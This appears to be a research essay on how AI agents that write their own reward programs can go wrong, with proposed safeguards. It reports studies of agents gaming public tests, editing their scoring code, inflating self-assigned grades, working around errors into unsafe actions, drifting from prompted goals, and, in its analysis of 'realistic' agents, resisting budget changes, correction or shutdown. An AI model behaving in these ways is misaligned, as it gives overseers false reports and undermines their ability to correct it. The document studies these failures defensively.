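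Code that left out the tiebreak could get a perfect score on a test of randomly played games. It was also right about at least 98% of the states the planner visited. But an agent that planned with this code won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, while an agent that also had the full rules won 49.5%. The tiebreak decides who wins, so leaving it out is as much a mistake about the reward as about the environment.

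The chance that a test of N random games misses a rule is (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability that one random game triggers it. When p is 2.5%, a test of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time, and a test of 200 games almost never misses it. If the rule came up in one random game in 10,000, a test of 200 games would miss it 98% of the time. Aguilar Martín multiplies the probability of a miss by how much the miss hurts play to get the expected harm.

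GPT-5.4 models translated rules into code well when the prompt stated them, but more examples didn't help them infer the missing rule, even when the examples were chosen to reveal it. In small games with complete rules, however, code that passed the random test was also correct in every state the planner reached. The danger comes from unwritten requirements that ordinary cases rarely test.

### How search favours overrated plans

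Even without a bug, choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans that the program happens to overrate. Suppose a planner compares N equally good plans, and the program's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will pick the plan with the largest error in its favour. On average, the program overrates that plan by 1.54 if there are 10 plans, 2.51 if there are 100 and 3.24 if there are 1,000.

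An agent could average the scores of several programs. If K programs make independent errors, averaging divides the standard deviation by √K, so nine programs cut the overrating to a third. But programs from one generator are likely to share some errors, since they come from the same prompt and training. If any two programs' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) times that of a single program. The table uses ρ = 0.5.

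| Plans compared | One program | Nine programs, independent errors | Nine programs, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.51 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.84 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.08 | 2.42 |

Adding more programs hardly helps in the last column. With 1,000 plans, even a million programs would leave an overrating of 2.29.

Real plans differ in quality, so a longer search also finds better ones. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors in their scores, the winner of 1,000 plans has an average score of 4.58, half of which is true value and half error. The winner's average true value rises from 1.09 in a search of 10 plans to 2.29 in a search of 1,000. This kind of overrating is therefore no reason to search less, though the winning score shouldn't be trusted.

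Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits the empty-list bug and scores higher than any plan that doesn't. A planner that compares 10 random plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan, and one that compares 1,000 has a 63% chance. A planner that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. A planner that improves its best plan step by step, rather than drawing plans at random, can find one much sooner.

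### Planning for the grade

Some alignment researchers conclude that nobody should build an agent whose aim is to find plans that a grader rates highly. One critic imagines a mother who wants her two children to work hard at school, where one child cares about working hard and the other cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to learn what she fails to notice, and the problem gets worse as that child becomes more capable. If the mother became a better judge, she would be harder to fool, but the child would still have a reason to try.

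The critic objects to only some uses of grades. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best isn't looking for the plan most likely to fool their own judgement. Rewards used in training are also a separate matter, because they shape an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming what it wants.

A defender replied that whoever gives the first child its values can also get them slightly wrong. A child who values difficult work might enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Whether it is safe to consider only three plans depends on where those plans came from. A grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find its mistakes. It can also give its highest rating to finding out what people want before doing anything else, an advantage that supporters of the third view should like.

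The critic's side answered that the two agents treat their own mistakes differently. An agent that wants diamonds, and notices that its idea of a diamond is vague, has a reason to make the idea more precise before it builds a factory, while an agent that wants high grades for diamonds has a reason to leave it vague. The defender doubted that the distinction is so clear. An agent that wants diamonds may also want to save energy by allowing some impurities, and asking how many it can allow already means testing the limits of its own concept.

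A plan's grade combines a prediction of the outcome with a score for that outcome. This exchange draws a useful distinction for reward programs between an agent that cares about the score of the real outcome, and so wants accurate predictions, and one that cares only about the plan's grade, and so gains from overly optimistic predictions. In the procedure for the dataset job, the agent reruns its reward program on the real files and repairs the plan if the score falls short. This corrects bad predictions but not flaws in the program, because two empty files score 1 both in the plan and on the disk.

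The critic is therefore right about a single cycle of planning: the search does look for whatever the program overrates. The agent as a whole is pursuing the score only if the generator then treats an easy, perfect score as a finished job, rather than opening the files and discarding the program.

### Literal code and second drafts

*Foom & Doom 2* predicts that literal-minded failures will return with a future kind of AI, closer to the brain, that gets its desires from a reward function. Today's language models get most of their behaviour from imitating human text, and they pick up human common sense from it. The future AI would instead pursue what its code rewards, even if the programmer meant something else, like the game-playing program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

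Replacing the code with a neural network trained on human judgements wouldn't help, according to the essay. Developers can use such networks today because they optimise against them only gently. Under stronger optimisation, a language model finds answers that the network wrongly rates highly, such as one word repeated over and over. The essay's author still expects a good reward function to look like readable code, once somebody works out what to write.

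An agent that generates its reward programs combines these cases. The planner optimizes the code exactly as written, but the language model that wrote the code has common sense learned from human text and can revise it. If the agent ends up with two empty files, the model can inspect them, find no drawings, and add a line that requires 1,000 rows. WorldCoder rewrites its reward function after a wrong guess, which shows that this kind of repair can work.

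But in WorldCoder the environment gives the true reward, so a mistake always shows up as a contradiction. The dataset agent has to notice that a result looks wrong, and a planner that searches hard may find wrong results that look fine. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on how such functions shape an agent's desires, makes the stronger claim that a penalty for lying that depends only on visible behaviour is the same as a penalty for getting caught, so the agent may learn to hide its lies.

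A second draft of the reward function can also come too late. *Foom & Doom 2* accepts that an agent that keeps learning will correct most mistakes after making them, except for actions it can't undo and experiences it deliberately avoids. The dataset agent can refill an empty file, but it can't get back money it has spent or recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Feedback loops at run time

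A language model that tries something, reads the result and tries again is searching, even without an explicit planner. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that such loops can raise a score, even an implicit one, and cause harmful side effects without any change to the model's weights. They called this effect in-context reward hacking.

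Pan (2026) reports in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* that when GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote Twitter posts to make them more engaging, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. The effect grew with the number of rounds and appeared even when GPT-4 was instructed to avoid toxic posts. In the Claude 3 family, it was worse in larger models. Four GPT-4 agents competing for attention also became more engaging and more toxic.

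The loop can also change how a model acts. In ToolEmu, which simulates software tools such as payment apps, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used error messages to get past obstacles, and took more unsafe actions as they worked around more errors. When the researchers made errors more frequent, GPT-3.5 broke more of the constraints on its task. Similarly, if an archive refuses the dataset agent a download because of the licence, the agent may find a copy on a site that doesn't enforce it.

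*Honesty to Subterfuge* found that two ordinary public models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, could come to game their tasks just by attempting them repeatedly and reflecting between attempts. Earlier researchers had seen comparable behaviour in models they had first trained on a series of tasks with loopholes.

All those models are old, but *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from 2026, reports results for three frontier models that tried to speed up code for graphics processors or improve algorithms. The agents saw their scores on public tests, and the researchers also scored the code on hidden tests. The public score improved and the hidden score didn't in 73.8% of the attempts to speed up code and 46.8% of the attempts to improve algorithms.

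These figures cover more than the word "hacking" suggests. They include agents that cheat, but also agents that honestly tune their code to the public tests and make gains that don't carry over. In both cases, the public score is misleading to someone who relies on it. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100, which is consistent with a longer search finding more plans that the score overrates.

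The same experiments tested something close to the second draft by having agents review their own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the public score. On graphics code, this cut the share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On algorithms, it had no consistent effect, and in some settings the share went up. A model can therefore catch some of its own exploits when made to review its work, but not reliably.

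### Limits on search

The simplest limit is to stop early. The rise between 10 and 100 steps is good evidence that this avoids some false gains, although about a quarter of attempts had already gone wrong after 10. The rise doesn't show how much real improvement a 10-step limit would prevent. If the errors are small and evenly spread, stopping early misses good plans for little benefit.

How the planner decides to stop searching may matter more. Suppose 5% of the plans that a language model proposes would produce a good dataset, and one in 1,000 would exploit the empty-list bug. A planner that accepts the first plan to pass the program has about a 2% chance of accepting an exploit. A planner that collects 10,000 plans and picks the passing plan that takes the least work will have about 500 good plans and ten exploits to choose from, and it will choose an exploit because empty files take the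 least work to produce. The first planner is safer only because exploits are rare among the proposed plans, so this protection weakens if training has taught the model to propose them.

*Reward Function Design* favors blocking particular updates to an agent's desires in particular situations over stopping updates at a fixed cut-off, which it considers too crude. It suggests that people's compassion seems to work this way, since they learn it around others and don't unlearn it when they are alone.

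A planner can also lower the scores of plans that the program is likely to score inaccurately. Suppose true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A familiar plan scores 2, with a typical error of 0.5, and a strange plan scores 4, with a typical error of 2. The best estimate of a plan's true value is its score divided by 1 plus the square of its typical error. That gives 1.6 for the familiar plan and 0.8 for the strange one, so the planner should pick the familiar plan. However, the typical errors are hard to know. Disagreement among several programs is a natural measure, but a flaw that they all share produces no disagreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious robots did avoid lava more often, but on small grid maps where the possible rewards included a penalty for it.

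A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposes a different way to make the agent cautious: passing its reward w through the function 1 − e^(−αw), which makes it averse to risk. With α = 1, the agent prefers a guaranteed reward of 1 (worth 0.63) to an even chance of 3 or nothing (worth 0.475). The commenter mainly wants an AI system to prefer a modest, safe payment to a gamble on seizing power, but also believes that this makes reward hacking trivial to prevent. The function wouldn't help with a flawed reward program, because it keeps guaranteed rewards in the same order. The agent would still prefer exploiting a bug for a guaranteed reward of 3 to doing the intended task for a reward of 1.

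The evidence is strongest for fresh checks. Suppose a planner uses one program to pick the best of 1,000 equally good plans, and a second program then scores the winner. The second score is right on average if the two programs' errors are independent, but it still overrates the winner by 1.62 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A check written by somebody else is therefore more useful than another sample from the same generator.

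Whether a test finds a fault also depends on which cases it covers. Aguilar Martín built a minimal game in which the player has to work out something hidden, and a faulty function for working it out. The function passed all 8,156 comparisons in a test on 2,000 random games, but the agent that used it lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault, in 4 of 8,190 comparisons. A program that searched for a contradiction found one after examining only 17 states. Aguilar Martín designed the game to make the fault visible in this way, and a trusted planner may be hard to find outside games. But someone can at least inspect the plan that an agent with a generated reward is about to carry out, instead of testing the reward program on typical cases.

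A hidden test remains an independent check only as long as the planner doesn't search against it. If the agent generates another plan each time the test fails and keeps the first one that passes, it is optimising against the test as well as the reward.

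## What keeps generated rewards stable when the agent can revise them

An agent that can't change a hidden test can still change its own reward program. When the dataset agent runs out of money, it can write a new program that raises the limit from $1,000 to $2,000. In Pressman's procedure, the agent writes a new program every cycle anyway, so this change wouldn't stand out.

For the budget to survive, something other than the current program has to preserve it. That could be the language model's weights, which stay the same unless somebody retrains it, or the prompt containing the client's request. It could also be the agent's memory of earlier cycles, or a check that the agent can't alter.

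### Three agents that can change their own goals

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future.

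Suppose the dataset agent has spent $990 and still needs 130 drawings. If it keeps the $1,000 limit, it will go on looking for free drawings, with a 30% chance of finding enough. If it raises the limit to $2,000, it will later buy the drawings for $400, which has a 90% chance of working. Each reward program gives 1 to a complete dataset within its limit and 0 to anything else.

- A hedonistic agent scores each possible future with the program it will have by then.
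- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present program, and assumes that it will keep acting as it does now whatever it does to that program.
- A realistic agent also uses its present program, but predicts that it will act on the new program once it has switched.

| Agent | Expected score if it keeps the limit | Expected score if it raises the limit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.3 | 0.9 | Raises it |
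| Ignorant | 0.3 | 0.3 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.3 | 0 | Keeps it |

Of the three agents, only the realistic one has a reason to leave the limit alone. It predicts that raising the limit will lead to a dataset that costs $1,390, and its current program scores that dataset 0.

The hedonistic agent could do even better by switching to `return 1`. Everitt and colleagues proved that adopting a utility function that gives every situation the highest value is always optimal for such an agent. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. An ignorant agent has no such motive, but it might damage itself by accident because it expects to keep behaving as before.

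A realistic agent can still change itself, for example by rewriting its code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues proved that if it begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result of this kind, for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues proved theirs without that condition.

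The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. It also covers only the utility function, not the information the function receives. The chess agent could still tamper with the software that reports who won, and the dataset agent could change the recorded spending from $1,390 to $600 without changing its program.

### Which of the three writes reward programs

Pressman's procedure most resembles the ignorant agent. The planner searches for actions that should score well on the current program, as if that program were permanent, even though the next cycle replaces it.

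The agent would become hedonistic if we made one small change and had it pick the program on which its best plan scores highest, instead of drawing one at random. No program could score a plan higher than `return 1`, which gives every plan the maximum. Training could have the same effect if it rewarded the generator for programs that give high scores, which is one reason Pressman would train on later verified reward instead.

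A realistic agent would have to judge each new program by an older one, but it could still write new programs. In the earlier example, program B gave the files a score of 0.87, and the agent considered switching to a program that only checks for the missing 130 drawings. B would favor the switch, because acting on the narrower program should raise B's score to 1. A program that enforces the $1,000 limit would reject a change that raised the budget. An agent can therefore rewrite its intermediate programs as often as it likes, provided that some higher-level standard stays fixed. The weave-agent's final tests are such a standard, and a defender of the fixed-function view could fairly call them the agent's utility function for the length of the job.

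Pressman argues that the further ahead an agent plans, the less its goals should change, because changing them wastes the effort already spent pursuing them. Suppose each cycle produces a new program with a 5% chance of changing the agent's goals. A 10-cycle plan then has a 60% chance of finishing without such a change, and a 100-cycle plan has a 0.6% chance. An agent with a generator this unreliable could finish an afternoon's work, but probably not a month-long project.

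### Agents that can set or edit their own scores

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a simple version of the hedonistic agent. Wireheading means raising a reward by interfering with its measurement. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles, under three conditions:

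- Control: the reward is an outside score of the model's answer.
- Honest: the model also grades its own answer, but the reward is still the outside score.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade is the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries in the Selfgrade condition, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Accuracy probably stalled because nearly all summaries earned close to the maximum reward, so training couldn't favor good summaries over bad ones. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can overstate its results and still solve most of the problems.

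Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest. The model graded itself with the same prompt in both conditions, so the difference comes from letting the grade determine the reward.

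The 0.55 is harder to interpret because the outside score for summaries measures their overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from this. The models are also small, and they only had to write a high number. An agent that writes reward programs would have to write a lenient program, which may take longer to learn and be harder to spot.

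Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested agents that could edit the code that scored them. The agents were asked to improve a machine-learning model and were not told to change the scoring code, but they changed it in half of the runs. When the researchers computed the score from a clean copy outside the agents' workspace, the share of compromised results fell to zero, and the median run took about 25% to 31% longer.

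The 50% figure may not be typical of current agents, because the experiment used two old, small models, TinyLlama and Qwen. The rate was the same for both. The figure also combines equal numbers of runs from two versions of the agent, so one version may have edited the scoring code nearly every time and the other almost never. Any edit to that code counted as an attempt, even a careless one.

### How well a goal in the prompt survives

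The client's request can stay in the prompt throughout a job, but the model also reads everything that has happened since. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether this leads to goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given. Four models from 2024 each managed a simulated investment fund. The prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and the agent then received emails and news articles in favour of a competing goal. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measures how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its original goal.

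When the prompt only described the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profit. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly in every model.

In a harder test, the agents were told to pursue profit for a while and then go back to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 steps of seeking profit, which took over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The models were generally better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already held. A dataset agent with the same weakness might stop collecting unlicensed drawings but leave the ones it had already collected in the folder.

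Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length produced much less drift, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main cause. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense produced more drift as the nonsense accumulated. They concluded that the models were copying the pattern of their previous behaviour, although they call this evidence only suggestive. If this explanation is right, a generator with its old reward programs in its history will tend to write more like them, whether or not they were good.

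In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. These models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a second simulation, where the agent prioritized hospital patients, nearly all the models recovered after taking over a run that had drifted. The stock simulation gave them more tools and more possible actions, which may have made the right correction less obvious.

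A model's weights can also lead it to stop following its prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the prompt and then 12 programming requests, with ten runs of each experiment. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check, while the code contained comments in favor of the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but broke it in every run by the ninth request. When the rule required the check and the comments favored speed, the model showed little drift.

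Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to both of those rules. A different rule required the agents to leave personal records unaltered, and there GPT-5 mini and Haiku drifted towards protecting privacy. Grok drifted away from a rule that protected privacy. These results fit the evidence that models have some fairly stable preferences. But the weights preserve preferences learned in training, and no developer trained a model to have a preference about one client's $1,000 limit.

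### Rules that drop out of memory

A long job can produce more text than a language model can read at once. The surrounding software then has the model summarise its work so far and replaces the history with the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what these summaries leave out. One task was to rebuild a piece of software from scratch, and its rules banned copying, internet access and any implementation derived from the original.

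On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Because each summary is based on the previous one, a lost rule doesn't come back.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The client's request for 1,000 drawings would be more likely to stay in the summary than an instruction not to use work by living artists. If the summary omits that instruction, a reward program based on it will count the drawings without checking whether they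 use living artists' work.

The loss of a rule from an agent's summary doesn't always explain why the agent breaks it. In the rebuilding task, cheating began before the first summary, when the rules were still in the prompt. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule could even lead to its omission, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

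*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a similar test with 20 project constraints mentioned over 88 turns of conversation. After three rounds of summarising, the model had only 46% of them right. For the rest, it used default choices without expressing any doubt.

Summaries can also introduce new instructions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that a summary often adds a plan, which the agent can't later distinguish from an established fact. If the dataset agent's summary lists "raise the limit to $2,000" as a next step, the generator might treat it as the client's permission. Before the agent reads the summary, the paper's method deletes entries that the record doesn't support.

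The easiest way to protect the client's original rules is to copy the request word for word into the prompt in every cycle. Pressman's procedure already does this, because the context it gives the generator always begins with the task. The procedure would not preserve instructions the client adds later unless the software also copies those into every prompt.

### When the agent's concepts change

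A reward program can also stop measuring what it was written to measure without anyone editing it. The dataset program checks every row for a licence. Suppose the agent learns that an archive grants rights to whole collections rather than single drawings, and reorganises its files so that each row has a collection number and the licences are in a separate table. `row.get("licence")` now returns no value, so the program gives every dataset a score of 0. The agent wouldn't discard the program, because it still runs without an error.

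de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the general problem. An ontology, in this context, is the set of things that an agent's model of the world contains. If an agent's goal refers to something in its old ontology, replacing the ontology may leave the goal undefined. de Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, it has to work out which quantum states count as the right temperature.

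de Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five positions. An algorithm looks for translations between the two models that let each reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

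In the best of ten runs, the ends of the long corridor corresponded to the ends of the short one. The middle position corresponded to each of the two inner positions with a probability of about one half. The goal therefore became the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to have a finite number of states and to use the same sensors and actions.

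Another approach is for the agent to keep the client's wish in words, such as "we must be free to publish every drawing", and have a language model write a new program that looks up the licence for each collection. The model doesn't have to search for a translation between the old files and the new ones, because its training text probably included enough about licences to cover how collections work.

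This moves the problem from the program's variables to the meaning of the words. Suppose the agent learns that an image generator made some of the drawings, and that the law on who owns them differs between countries. Neither the old program nor the sentence determines whether the client is free to publish them. The reward generator will apply one interpretation, and may apply a different one in the next cycle. If several programs written from the same sentence give different results for these drawings, the agent should treat that as a reason to ask the client.

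Recording the client's reasons would help. The essay *On Goal-Models* proposes thinking of a goal as a model of how the world should be, rather than a function that scores every possible world. Someone who wants to build a cathedral, for example, may have a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together without being able to score all the alternatives. A commenter argues that such a model could help in an ontological crisis, because the agent can use the connections between the goal's parts to repair the goal when one part turns out not to exist. If the agent knows that the client cares about licences because of a past lawsuit, it can look for drawings that carry little legal risk, even where "licence" no longer applies. The essay's author calls the idea "fairly inchoate", and neither the author nor the commenter reports testing it.

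An agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal in terms of its own inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. The dataset agent's goal could be to receive a message in which the client approves the work. de Blanc rejects this approach because the signal only stands in for what people want, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it.

### Stability against correction

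The realistic agent judges changes by its present program, which becomes a problem when the client decides to raise the budget. The program still gives 0 to any dataset that costs more than $1,000. Accepting the new limit can therefore only lower the agent's score under that program, so the agent would do better to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. Pressman similarly argues that an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would never reach the later stages of its plan.

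A realistic agent will also prefer to stop learning if it learns by replacing its utility function. Dewey's value learner avoids this because its formula never changes. The client's message about the budget moves probability from r3, which enforces the old limit, to r2, which doesn't. The agent expected from the start to learn in this way. But it would have a reason to resist correction of its rule for updating the probabilities, even if that rule is flawed.

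Menon and colleagues tested whether a model would accept a change of goal from its operator. The agent spent 15 steps maximising profit, then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched straight away, and the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers also did well. The researchers didn't announce the change, so the models that kept maximising profit may not have noticed it.

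They also warn that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct, but their results are more encouraging. GPT-5.1 was the most resistant to drift and also switched goals when the prompt changed, while Qwen3-235B inherited drift from another model and then ignored its operator's correction. Qwen gave its history too much weight in both cases. An agent that keeps referring back to the current prompt can resist an email from a stranger and still accept a correction from its operator. However, the agent was choosing between two simple goals and could not stop anyone from editing the prompt. A capable agent that judged the edit by its old goal might try to prevent it if it could.

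Who changed a reward program and why matters more than how many lines they changed. An agent should be free to rewrite a whole program after reorganising its files, but it should need the client's authority to change even one number in the budget.

### Four practical anchors

A verified reward is the best-supported source of stability. In Africa and Ting's Honest condition, reward kept tracking accuracy even though the models sometimes overrated themselves, because the grades they gave themselves didn't affect it. But a verified reward arrives late. If the budget check runs only when the dataset is finished, the agent may already have spent the $1,390. A verified reward also doesn't constrain anything it doesn't measure.

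Some checks can run throughout the job, as long as the agent can use them but not edit them. Atinafu and Cohen found that using a protected copy of the scoring code and restricting access to the test data added only about 2% to the running time of a control agent that made no edits. They also ran scripted attacks to test what a determined agent could do. Protecting the scoring code stopped every attempt to falsify the score, but the attacks still succeeded in every run by using the hidden test data during training. They failed completely only when the researchers blocked that as well. A read-only budget check likewise needs a trustworthy spending figure, which should come from the bank and not from a file the agent maintains.

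Version history, a record of each program and the changes made to it, has less direct support, because none of these experiments gave an agent a protected record of its old reward programs. Putting the record in the prompt could backfire, given the evidence that models copy their past behaviour. Software outside the model could make better use of it by running the old and new programs on the same files whenever the agent revises the program. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 although the files and the spending are unchanged, the agent has gained the point by changing the program. This check would catch a spending limit raised after the agent overspent, but not one raised in advance, when both programs still give the same score. The software should therefore also run the original program at the end of the job.

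Human approval is the natural way to allow legitimate corrections, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *Text2Reward* and *ICPL*, people improved generated rewards by watching videos of simulated robots and commenting on their behaviour, not by deciding whether to accept a change to a program. If an agent writes 200 programs a day and each takes two minutes to read, the reviewer needs six hours and 40 minutes. The client could instead approve only changes to the final check, the budget and the list of acceptable licences. A reviewer who sees the old and new versions side by side will easily notice that 1,000 has become 2,000, but will find it much harder to notice that a program has never checked for an empty list, because nothing there has changed.
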